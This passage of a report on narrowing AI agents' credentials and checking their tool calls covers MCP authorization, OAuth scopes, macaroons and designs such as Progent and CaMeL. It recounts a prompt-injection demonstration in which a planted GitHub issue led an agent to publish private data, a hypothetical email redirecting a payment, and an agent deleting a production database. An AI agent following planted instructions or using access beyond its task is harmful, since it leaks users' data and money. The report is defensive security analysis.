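Two surveys from 2026 show roughly what operators do in practice. The password-management company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in late May and early June. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports the results. Nandakumara discusses the other survey, which covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers.

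| Reported answer | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Their agents can reach sensitive information | 71% | 1Password survey, all respondents |
| They grant agents persistent access to systems and secrets | 40% | 1Password survey, developers |
| An agent took an unintended action after following instructions in something it read | 47% | 1Password survey, developers |
| They let AI take actions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% | Survey of 1,100 |
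| They deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% | Survey of 1,100 |
| They can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Survey of 1,100 |
| Defining what an agent may do is one of their two main controls | about 25% | Survey of 1,100 |

1Password and Illumio both sell controls that look more attractive if agents have too much access, and 1Password is building a system that issues credentials to individual agents. The articles paraphrase the survey questions, and the wording could matter a good deal. For example, 1Password's respondents said that agents accessed about twice as much data as anyone had approved. A company could know this only if it had recorded what it approved and logged what its agents opened. One respondent, a network administrator, called the audit trails for non-human accounts at their company "basically nonexistent".

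The last row of the table is more informative, because there is no obvious reason to understate it. Most respondents in that survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they named their main controls, explicit permissions came last, while guardrails (instructions and constraints built into the AI itself) came near the top. Respondents apparently accept the principle but find the alternatives easier to set up.

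1Password also reports that 33% of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to over-privileged non-human identities. These identities include scripts and service accounts as well as agents. The figure also doesn't show what share of incidents excess access caused. If Microsoft's figures are roughly right, almost every identity in a large company has more access than it uses, so almost any incident will involve an over-privileged identity, whether or not the excess access caused it.

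Comparing companies that grant broad access with those that grant narrow access would be better, but it could also mislead. Companies that use agents heavily probably grant more access, and have more incidents because their agents do more. Companies that manage permissions carefully may also keep better logs, and so detect incidents that others miss. To isolate the effect of access, someone would have to give similar agents the same work under broad and narrow grants and count the losses.

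### How practice compares with official advice

Operators get fairly consistent advice to limit agents' access. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MCP's documentation recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them. Parkinson and colleagues cite Microsoft guidance from July 2026 that each agent should have its own identity with a specific scope. Singapore's regulator, as mentioned earlier, wants organisations to limit an agent's access while they are still planning it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" (MeriTalk, 2026). He was giving his own view, not announcing a federal rule.

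Common practice departs from nearly all of this advice. Agents use their users' accounts, keep access after the task ends and start with scopes that cover anything they might be asked to do. But the advice is also harder to follow than it looks. MCP recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more as needed, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that people approve such requests almost regardless of what they contain. Unless software or an administrator decides some of the requests, agents could gradually end up with the same broad access.

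Officials at the same conference disagreed about human oversight of agents. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cuts to staff and contract support, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. If he is right about staffing, the restrictions have to work without a person checking each action.

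### When a broad grant is reasonable, and who pays if it isn't

A blocked agent does less work, so restrictions reduce the time it saves its operator. Anthropic describes sandboxes (isolated environments) as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. It also reports that business customers who use its automated check produce about 25% more code changes than others. Those customers may have been more enthusiastic users to begin with, and the check removes interruptions without widening any credential. Still, it seems safe to assume that interruptions slow the work somewhat.

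Broad access is also harmless in some settings. An agent that works on a copy of a project, with invented data and no credentials for anything outside the copy, can have every permission within it. The worst it can do is ruin the copy, so a detailed policy to prevent that isn't worth the time it takes to write.

With more at stake, an operator can weigh the benefit of broad access against the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that broad access makes an agent worth an extra 40,000 dollars a year to a company but carries a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a 5 million dollar loss. The expected loss is 5,000 dollars a year, so broad access looks sensible. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 50,000 dollars a year and broad access is a mistake. The company would struggle to learn from experience which risk it faces, because the probability of ten years without an incident is about 99%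 in the first case and 90% in the second.

Suppose the company has only 500,000 dollars. It cannot lose more than that, so at a chance of 1 in 100 its own expected loss is 5,000 dollars a year. The other 45,000 dollars of expected loss falls on customers, creditors and anyone else it cannot repay. The company still gains from granting broad access, even though the total expected loss exceeds the benefit. In the PocketOS case, much of the disruption fell on the car-rental businesses and their customers, who had no say in what the token allowed.

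Contracts, insurance and the courts can move some of this loss back to the operator. Nandakumara says that regulators and courts have consistently held organisations accountable for what the agents they deploy do. He would hold the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible, and notes that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable. Jason Meller of 1Password would choose whoever authorised the agent's access. Companies have not settled the matter internally. Of 1Password's respondents, 65% thought that someone other than the person now responsible should be, and 5% said that the agent itself is accountable.

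Naming a manager could change what the manager approves, though it does not compensate a customer. At present, the scope is often picked by a developer who wants a connector to work by the end of the day. That developer benefits from a broad token immediately, and under Meller's rule would also have to answer for what the agent did with it.

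## How can a credential be narrowed to one task?

To get a narrow token, an agent's software has to request a small scope and the service has to offer one. Some program then has to check the token on every request. MCP sets the rules for these steps for tool connectors. Its current version, released on 28 July 2026, has stricter rules on authorization (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) traces the changes to confused-deputy failures and to confusion over which service a token was meant for.

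### From consent to the service's check

Suppose the woman with the accountant connects her assistant to a new calendar connector that runs on the web. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), her question about Thursday goes through roughly these steps:

1. The assistant's software sends the request without a token. The connector refuses it and replies with the scope the request needs, such as "calendar:read", and a pointer to its authorization server, the service that issues tokens for it.
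2. The software opens her browser at the authorization server and passes on the scope and the connector's address.
3. She approves, and the authorization server sends a code back to the software through her browser.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a secret that it prepared in step 2, so somebody who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The software repeats its request with the token. The connector checks that the token is valid, that the authorization server issued it for this connector and that its scope covers the operation. Then it returns Thursday's entries.

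The model only selects the calendar lookup. Ordinary software does the rest, so a calendar entry that causes the model to try something else doesn't affect the check in step 5.

If she later asks the assistant to decline a meeting, the connector refuses again and indicates that the write scope is required. The software then takes her back to the authorization server for a new token, which the specification calls step-up authorization. This works well for adding scopes as a task grows, but no step removes them when the task ends. Because the software should request the new scope together with all the scopes it requested before, after a few weeks of varied work her assistant could have a token for everything she has asked it to do. An operator who wants one token per task has to start a new authorization for each task.

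The rule addresses an ambiguity in earlier versions, which did not make clear whether new scopes should replace old ones or add to them. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, an engineering post by a software company, describes an endless loop that occurred when connectors requested precise scopes and an agent's software did not combine them. Each new token lacked a permission that the last one had, so the software kept requesting new ones. Combining the scopes ends the loop, but the token's permissions then only grow.

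A token can also start out broad. If the connector's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the agent's software requests every scope on the connector's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. If a connector's author makes this mistake, the agent can receive an all-purpose token even if its software follows the specification exactly.

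### What a token can restrict

| A token can limit | Narrow example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | Read issues, change nothing | Leaks of anything the agent can read |
| The resource | One repository | Any permitted operation in that repository |
| The audience, meaning the service that accepts it | This connector only | Misuse at this connector |
| The lifetime | One hour | Anything that takes less than an hour |
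| The holder | The program with a matching key | Misuse by that program |

Limiting a token to certain operations and resources reduces what a misled agent can do. Limits on its audience, lifetime and holder mainly protect against theft. They do little against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction is still the token's rightful holder and uses it at the right service before it expires.

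To limit a token's audience to one connector, the agent's software has to name that connector when it requests the token, and the connector has to reject tokens issued for any other service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also prohibits a connector from passing on the token it receives. If the calendar connector calls a separate calendar service, it uses a second token of its own. Otherwise, callers could use the same token to call the calendar service directly, bypassing the connector's checks and rate limits, and the service's logs could attribute requests to the wrong party.

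The ban means that narrowing the assistant's token does not narrow the connector's. The assistant may have a read-only token for the connector while the connector has full access to the calendar. A bug in the connector's check could then let the assistant change the calendar despite its read-only token.

The same document recommends short-lived access tokens to reduce the damage from leaks. A thief who copies only the access token loses access within the hour. But the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the assistant obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so the assistant may keep access for months.

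MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A 2023 internet standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) addresses this by tying a token to a private key. The software using the token signs each request with the key, so a copied token is useless without it. Services have to support DPoP, and the software has to store the key where a thief can't also copy it. DPoP is not one of the standards that MCP's core authorization rules build on.

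### What OAuth scopes leave out

GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* defines scopes as "named groups of permissions". Some scopes are much broader than others. The scope "user:email" lets an application read a user's private email addresses and nothing else, while "repo" grants full access to public and private repositories, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*.

A scope is usually a fixed label that the service's developers chose before any particular user or task existed. It can identify an operation, such as reading files, much more easily than a specific resource, because resources differ between users and change every day. A service would need millions of labels to have one for each of its users' repositories. The "repo" scope therefore doesn't specify which repositories a token covers, and the token works on every repository its user can reach.

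*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines a way for software to request access with a structured description instead of a label. The description has fields such as the type of access, the actions and the location. One of the standard's examples is a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant. The authorization server can show the user those details and record them in the token, and the bank can then refuse any other payment. An agent's software could similarly request permission to read issues in one named repository.

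Every service has to define its own fields and write code to enforce them, which is much more work than checking for a label. Somebody also has to fill in the fields for each task. If the model does this after reading untrusted text, an attacker may influence the request, and the user then has to notice a wrong payee on the consent screen. That is a weak check, given how often people approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. MCP's core rules do not build on this standard.

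### The GitHub token

GitHub's connector shows how much these choices matter. The coding agent from the previous section had a classic token, the older type, with the "repo" scope. In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, the agent's developer can reach 50 repositories. The agent has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. If every tool worked in every repository, the token would allow about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, 800 of which could change something. The agent needs only two of these combinations to summarise one repository's issues.

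In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how an attacker could use the access that an agent's task doesn't need. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration account with several private repositories and one public one, a simple Pacman game. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and Invariant Labs filed one that contained instructions for an agent. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the public repository's open issues.

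The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the Pacman repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request named a private project and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many switch to "Always Allow". The connector had no bug and did what its token allowed. The attack shows that a safety-trained model was not enough to prevent it, though a single staged attack can't show how often such attacks would succeed.

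GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens let a user choose which repositories they cover and which operations they allow. One limited to reading a single repository would have stopped this attack, and either limit alone would have been enough. With read and write access to only the Pacman repository, the agent could have opened a pull request but would have had no private repository to copy from. With read-only access to every repository, it could have collected the private data but not published it on GitHub. Restricting the repository is safer, because an agent that has already read private data may find another way to send it out, such as a web request.

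According to GitHub (2026), its connector hides the tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token, which is safer, the connector shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to refuse what the token doesn't allow. The model therefore sees a long list of tools that mostly won't work, and it may waste some calls on them. When a user logs in through OAuth, the connector requests more scopes as needed.

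The narrow token's main drawback is that the developer's next task may need a different token. Invariant Labs argues that token permissions are often too rigid for agents, and recommends a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. This rule would also have stopped the attack, and it adapts to whichever repository the agent opens first. However, Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces such rules, and the rigidity depends partly on who creates the token. A GitHub App, an application with its own registration on GitHub, can obtain tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Software could request one at the start of each task. It should take the repository's name from the developer's request, before the agent has read any issues.

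### Whose account does the agent use?

The agent in the demonstration could reach private data because the connector works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. This takes no setup and has a safety advantage, since the agent can never exceed the user's permissions. But without a narrower token, the agent can do everything the user can. Logs may also record the agent's deletions under the user's name, which makes it hard to work out who deleted what.

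Microsoft recommends giving each agent a separate identity with a named human owner and a written purpose. It advises operators to keep this identity for the agent's life and to add permissions only for the duration of a particular task. Creating a new identity for every task would be harder to manage. With separate identities, an operator can disable one agent without locking out its user or stopping other agents. If several agents share a secret, revocation is slow and incomplete, and nobody can tell which agent used it.

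An agent with its own identity can create a different problem when several people use it. Suppose a company's support agent can read every customer's payment records because the finance team needs that access. An intern who is not allowed to see those records could ask the agent for them. If the agent provided them, it would be a confused deputy, even though the intern did not attack it and it stayed within its own permissions.

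The remedy is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If U, A and T are those sets of permissions, the agent should have their intersection, U ∩ A ∩ T. Say the intern asks the agent to summarise last week's complaints and the refunds that followed:

| Permission | Intern | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read complaints | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Read payment records | no | yes | yes | refused |
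| Reply to customers | yes | yes | no | refused |
| Delete complaints | yes | no | no | refused |

The agent can summarise the complaints but has to leave out the refunds. This is correct, if a little disappointing for the intern.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea as a chain of authority from the user through the operator, the agent and any sub-agents to the tool. In a well-designed system, permissions only narrow along the chain. The paper's review of 89 sources found few documented deployments in which every important action can be traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated and can be contested afterwards. MCP still leaves agent identity, delegation and authorization of individual requests to the operator, according to *MCP's Auth Hardening*, which the security vendor Tigera wrote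 before the July version of MCP was final.

The task's permissions, T, are much the hardest set to determine because they exist only as a sentence the user typed, while the user's and the agent's permissions are usually listed somewhere. T also often depends on the arguments of each call. The intersection rule has exceptions too. Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that its users could not modify, and a strict intersection would have blocked it. A program with legitimate authority of its own needs a separate credential for that authority, which it never uses on a user's behalf.

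### Exchanging a token for a weaker one

An authorization server can apply the intersection rule when an agent requests a token on a user's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines the request. The agent's software presents the intern's token and, optionally, one that identifies the agent. The server returns a new token, which can have a smaller scope, a different audience and the names of both parties. The complaints database would then receive both names, and its logs would show that the support agent was acting for the intern.

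Token exchange requires an extra request to the authorization server each time one program hands work to another, and the work stops if the server is down. Under the standard, the server's policy determines what the new token allows. A poorly written policy could give the token the agent's full permissions, so token exchange enforces the intersection rule only if the policy includes that rule.

### Macaroons and sub-agents

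Attenuation means deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that any holder can weaken without contacting a server. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or recover the key from the string.

The service starts with a secret key K and a serial number n. It computes s0 = H(K, n) and issues a token made up of n and s0. To add a restriction r1, such as "repository = pacman", the holder uses s0 as the key for the next hash:

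s1 = H(s0, r1)

The weaker token contains n, r1 and s1, but no longer s0. A second restriction r2, such as "read only", gives s2 = H(s1, r2), and the token then contains n, r1, r2 and s2.

When the service receives this token, it looks up K and recomputes the chain from the serial number and the listed restrictions. If the result matches s2, the list is intact, and the service checks whether the request satisfies every restriction. Someone who wants to remove "read only" would have to present s1, but they have only s2 and cannot compute s1 from it. If they delete the words but keep s2, the service's result will no longer match. Adding a line such as "writing allowed" does not help, because a request must satisfy every restriction and "read only" is still on the list.

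Suppose a parent agent is fixing the Pacman game with a macaroon that allows reading and writing in that repository until 17:00. At 14:00 it starts a sub-agent to summarise the open issues. Before handing over the token, the parent's software adds two restrictions, "read issues only" and "expires at 14:10". If the sub-agent follows a planted instruction, it can't change the code or open a private repository, and after 14:10 it can't read the issues either. If the sub-agent starts another agent, it can pass on this token or a more restricted one, but not the parent's.

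The protection fails if the sub-agent can find the parent's original token, for instance because both run on the same machine and can read the same files. The sub-agent's summary may also contain the planted instruction. The parent reads that summary and still has write access, so it may make the attacker's change to the code.

Macaroons have other limitations. A restriction such as "read issues only" works only if the service's developers have implemented it. Checking a token requires the secret key K, so another company's service cannot check one without help from the issuer. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its restrictions. Operators can use macaroons only with services that accept them, and GitHub's connector doesn't.

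### Read-only defaults and separate production credentials

Operators can narrow credentials a good deal without new kinds of token. Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, an agent starts with minimal scopes that cover only low-risk operations, such as reading and discovering what is available. This applies the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults to tokens.

To reduce how often requests for more access interrupt people, the guidance recommends that connectors ask for the scope an operation needs along with related scopes that people commonly use together. It also lists as a mistake the bundling of unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts. Connector authors have to decide for themselves which privileges are related, and an author who interprets "related" broadly could end up requesting something close to the all-purpose scope that the guidance warns against.

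Read-only access also tends to expand over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent's first job only involves reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, it grants more access than the agent needs instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making changes, with an extra approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data. An agent that investigates failing builds would then have write access only while it repairs one.

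Reading can also cause damage, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, where the agent copied what it had read. A read-only default therefore works best if it also limits which resources the agent can read.

Giving an agent a credential that works only in a test system keeps its mistakes out of production. GitHub's instructions for its connector, reproduced in Archestra's *GitHub's official MCP Server*, recommend using different tokens for different projects and environments and replacing each one regularly. An operator with five projects and three environments for each would need 15 tokens, and replacing them every three months would mean 60 replacements a year. People who find this tedious may well go back to sharing one token. An agent without production credentials also cannot repair the live system, so an operator who wants faults fixed overnight has to wake someone or accept the risk of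 giving the agent access.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

MCP's authorization process applies to connectors that an agent reaches over the web. A connector on the user's own machine is meant to take its credential from its environment, meaning the settings and files around it. GitHub suggests storing the token in an environment variable or a ".env" file, and mentions that some applications require it in a configuration file.

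An agent that can run commands on that machine can often read all of these. It could then send requests to GitHub without the connector, so hiding the connector's write tools would not stop it from writing. Only the token's scope would limit it. PocketOS lost its database through a request of this kind, made with a token from an unrelated file.

A credential broker is a program that holds a secret token and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent sends its request to the broker without a token. The broker checks where the request is going and whether the operator allows it, then adds the token, forwards the request to the service and passes the response back to the agent. Because the agent never has the token, it cannot leak it, save it for later or use it at another service. A connector on the web already does part of this job, since it calls other services with its own tokens, which the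 agent never sees.

A broker does not prevent misuse of the operations it permits. An agent that may delete volumes through a broker can still delete the wrong one. The broker also holds many secrets, which makes it an attractive target, and if the broker fails, every agent stops working. Its developers have to make sure it never sends a token to an address an attacker chose or returns one in an error message.

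The hardest requirement is that every request must go through the broker. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar assumption for their proposed credential issuer and call it their most demanding one, because connectors may have credentials that the issuer has no record of. A broker would not have protected PocketOS while the old token was still on the disk. The operator would also have had to stop the agent from contacting Railway except through the broker, for example by running it in an isolated environment whose only network connection leads there.

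### How quickly can an operator withdraw access?

An operator who notices something wrong can revoke the agent's token, but the revocation takes time to have full effect. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it has to spread to every service that accepts the token, some services store earlier approvals, and requests already under way run to completion. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without asking the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

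If a service doesn't check with the issuer whether a token has been revoked, the operator can stop the agent from renewing a one-hour token but may have to wait almost an hour for it to expire. At one request per second, the agent could make nearly 3,600 more requests before then. The service can instead check with the issuer on every request, but this slows requests slightly and makes the service depend on the issuer being available. A broker can stop adding the token, which takes effect immediately for any request it has not yet forwarded.

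Broad tokens are also harder to revoke, because revoking one stops everything that uses it. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists this among the risks of broad scopes. If the nightly backup, the website and an agent share one token, the person on duty may hesitate to revoke it on suspicion alone, and the agent keeps running in the meantime. Microsoft advises operators to practise disabling an agent and replacing its credentials before an emergency.

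Access that expires automatically will end even if nobody notices a problem. Parkinson and colleagues propose short leases, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, which an agent can give up early. In their invented example, an agent fixing a failing build reads the code first, requests write access six minutes later, and returns it after another six minutes, when the repair is done. If it had requested a full lease at the start, it would have had write access for 20 minutes. It isn't yet known whether real agents would return access early. GitHub App tokens last an hour, so shorter leases would need either services that check for revocation during use or a broker between the agent and the service.

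PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, far less time than even a six-minute lease allows. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that shortening an agent's access does not reduce the harm proportionally, because a leak can happen in seconds. They recommend either prohibiting irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

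## How can each tool call be checked against the task?

A six-minute token still allows every payment within its scope until it expires. Suppose the woman with the accountant connects her assistant to her bank and tells it to "pay invoice 4471 from Northgate Plumbing". The invoice in her mailbox is for 480 dollars, payable to an account ending in 902. A stranger has also emailed her, claiming that Northgate has moved to an account ending in 317 and asking for a copy of her latest bank statement.

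If the assistant believes the stranger, it asks the bank to send 480 dollars to the wrong account. The bank finds that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers transfers, so it pays. The assistant can also email the statement to the stranger, because its permission to send mail covers emails to the stranger as well as to the accountant. Both actions are within the assistant's scopes, even though the user asked for neither.

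Finer scopes would close only part of this gap between intention and permission. *Beyond OAuth* points out that some amounts aren't known yet when the user gives permission, as with a request to transfer a quarter of one account's balance to another. A structured request can name one payee and one amount, but her assistant learns both from the invoice, so it would have to ask her again before paying. A cap of 500 dollars per payment wouldn't close the gap either, because the stranger would still get 480 dollars.

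### Five levels of restriction

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an operator can restrict an agent: the tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and the access a sub-agent receives. For the invoice, the limits might look like this:

| Level | A limit for the invoice | What the stranger could still get |
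|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Mail search and bank transfers only | The payment |
| Current step | No transfer until the assistant has read the invoice | The payment |
| Arguments | 480 dollars, to the account ending in 902 | Nothing, if every tool has such a limit |
| Returned data | Only the sender, amount and account number from each email | The payment |
| Sub-agents | The sub-agent that reads mail has no access to the bank | The payment, if the parent trusts the sub-agent's summary |

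Hiding the email tool protects the bank statement. The payment is harder to protect because the right and wrong transfers use the same tool at the same step and differ only in an argument.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks each call and its arguments before running it, so developers have to build that check themselves. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway that issues a short-lived description of what a request allows, uses it to filter the tools before the agent plans, and checks the arguments and effects of the resulting calls.

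Other designs focus on data or delegation. *ToolMinimize* (2026) removes unnecessary sensitive data from an agent's tool calls. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) limits the access that coding agents can pass to sub-agents. Its software sets the limit for the whole task before the agent reads any files, and no sub-agent can receive access beyond it. The parent agent proposes how much access each sub-agent should get, so without the limit, anyone who misled the parent could also widen the sub-agent's access.

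### Progent: rules about arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's permissions as rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow a transfer only when the recipient is the account ending in 902 and the amount is $480. Ordinary software checks each call against the rules, blocks any call that no rule allows, and returns the reason so the agent can try something else.

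In the May 2026 version, a language model writes the initial rules before the assistant reads any mail. It receives the woman's request and the list of tools, and writes rules such as one that allows a mail search for "4471". These rules have to change as the assistant works, because the request contains neither the amount nor the account number. After each call, a model decides whether new rules might be needed, without seeing what the call returned. If so, it reads the result and proposes them.

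A solver, which is a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then searches for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows and A(P′) is the set for the new policy, the change takes effect automatically when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The operator can leave the decision to a person, or set the software to approve or deny every expansion. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

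This guarantee depends on how good the initial rules are. Suppose they don't allow transfers. Once the assistant has read the invoice, the model proposes a rule allowing a transfer of 480 dollars to the account ending in 902. The solver finds that this rule expands what is allowed, so the woman sees the account number before any money moves. If the stranger's email has misled the model, she sees an account ending in 317 instead and can notice the difference.

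But her request shows that the task is a payment, so the model may begin with a rule that allows a transfer to anyone. Replacing "anyone" with 902 is then a narrowing, which takes effect without her approval. The solver would also automatically accept replacing "anyone" with 317, the stranger's account, because the old rules already allowed it. This follows from the definition, not from a test. An operator can prevent it with a fixed rule that limits transfers to a list of trusted accounts. Progent applies that rule before the rules for the task.

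A policy also doesn't by itself limit how many times a call can be repeated. A second transfer of 480 dollars to the same account would match the same rule, unless an update had removed the rule after the first transfer.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which appeared two months before the current version, warned that malicious text in a tool's output might lead Progent to relax its rules. Requiring approval for expansions answers much of that criticism, as long as someone reads the requests. The paper also objects that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still influence what the agent tells its user. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

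### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the policy from information that services already publish, rather than having a language model write it, because a model can misread an instruction to apply least privilege. MiniScope reads which scopes each operation accepts and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if it includes all of the other's operations.

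For the invoice, the assistant would submit a plan to search the mail, open the invoice and make a transfer. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of operations it allows, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a higher total. Suppose opening an email works with scope A, which allows three operations, or scope B, which allows five, and downloading an attachment works only with B. Choosing separately gives A and B, with a total weight of eight, but B alone covers both operations with a weight of five. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations accept scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy.

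Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, since a scope that only allows deleting files scores lower than one that allows ten ways of reading them. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* adds that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of scopes is unique. If two sets tie, "least privilege" doesn't determine which one the agent should have.

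MiniScope then asks the user to approve the scopes once, for the session or always, as a phone does. After that it works as a credential broker. None of the ten applications in its evaluation is a bank, but if one were connected, the woman would approve reading mail and making transfers. If the stranger's email then led the assistant to send her statement, MiniScope would stop and ask her to approve the additional scope. The redirected payment would go through, because it uses a scope she has already approved. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that change only a call's arguments. The worst-case loss is therefore everything the bank would let the assistant transfer, compared with 480 dollars per call under a Progent rule that names the amount.

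### AgenTRIM: different tools at each step

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, narrow access as the agent works. Before deployment, AgenTRIM runs the agent to find out which tools it has and what they do. It labels tools that make lasting changes outside the agent as high-risk, and tools that only read as low-risk. At each step, the agent proposes its next calls:

- If all of them are low-risk, it gets every low-risk tool.
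- If all of them are high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed.
- If the proposal is mixed, it gets only the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

If the assistant proposes searching the mail and making a transfer together, the filter holds back the transfer. When the assistant later proposes only the transfer, the filter allows it. The filter would also allow the transfer if the stranger had misled the assistant, because the assistant's own proposal determines which high-risk tools are available.

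A second model, the judge, must therefore approve each high-risk call. It sees only a short summary of what the user asked for and what has happened since, not the agent's reasoning, so a misled agent can't use that reasoning to persuade it. But the summary draws on the tools' outputs, which include the stranger's email. If the summary lists 317 as Northgate's account, the judge has no basis for rejecting the call.

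### CaMeL: permissions attached to data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed CaMeL. Shi and colleagues say that CaMeL extracts the sequence of steps from the user's trusted request, so that untrusted data cannot change the sequence. For the invoice, the steps would be to find the email, read the amount and account number, and pay. The stranger's email might supply a value for one of these steps, but it couldn't add a step, so the bank statement would be safe.

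CaMeL also attaches capabilities to data. These restrict where a value may go, unlike the capabilities that Hardy wanted to give the compiler. The account number would carry a record that it came from an email, and a policy could keep such values out of a transfer's recipient field.

Such a policy would block the stranger, but it would also block Northgate, whose real account number comes from an email too. The system would need a reliable way to tell Northgate's messages from the stranger's, or it would have to ask the woman. According to *Beyond OAuth*, administrators typically write such policies in advance, and the policies apply to every task. Software outside the model enforces them. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and that the agent completes fewer tasks with it.

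### Two other ways to work out what a task needs

PAuth, the design in *Beyond OAuth*, has each service derive its own policy. The bank receives the woman's signed request, and its language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then uses the program to work out which transfer to expect and where each value in it should come from. Other services sign the values they return, so the agent cannot alter them on the way.

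If Northgate ran an invoice lookup service, the bank would expect a transfer with exactly the amount and account that the service returned for invoice 4471, and would question any other. But when the account number has to be found in the text of an email, only a language model can find it, and the bank cannot verify the model's answer, so PAuth always asks the user. The assistant can avoid this interruption by adding the highlighted account number to the request at the start, for her to confirm and sign.

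PAuth assumes that the agent may be fully compromised, which is a stronger assumption than most of these designs make. But it exposes the text of the user's request to the bank, relies on the bank's model to translate that request correctly, and requires the user to review every task carefully before submitting it.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, work from descriptions of the tools. In their risk-aware causal gating, each tool has a list of what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The software looks for a chain of tools that leads to the goal and adds a penalty for risky ones:

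score = number of steps + λ × total risk

The software scores each tool's risk as 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high. With the default λ of 2, it selects a chain of low-risk tools over a chain with one high-risk tool, even if the low-risk chain takes up to seven more steps.

The transfer tool stays hidden until the assistant needs it and a trusted step, such as the woman's own confirmation, has authorised it. Text in an email cannot count as authorisation. But once the tool is visible, nothing checks its arguments, so the assistant could get her confirmation for the invoice and then pay the account ending in 317.

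| Design | Who writes the policy | What enforces it | What the operator has to trust | The redirected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, from the request, plus any fixed rules | Software that checks each call | The initial rules and whoever approves expansions | Blocked if a rule names the right account |
| MiniScope | A solver, from the agent's plan and published scopes | Software that holds the credentials | The services' documentation and the user's approvals | Goes through |
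| AgenTRIM | The operator's risk labels, with a model judging risky calls | A software filter and the judge | The judge and the summary it reads | Depends on the judge |
| CaMeL | Usually administrators, in advance | Software that tracks data | The records attached to the data | Depends on which emails the policy trusts |
| PAuth | Each service's model, from the request | The service | The model's translation and the user's review | The bank asks the user |
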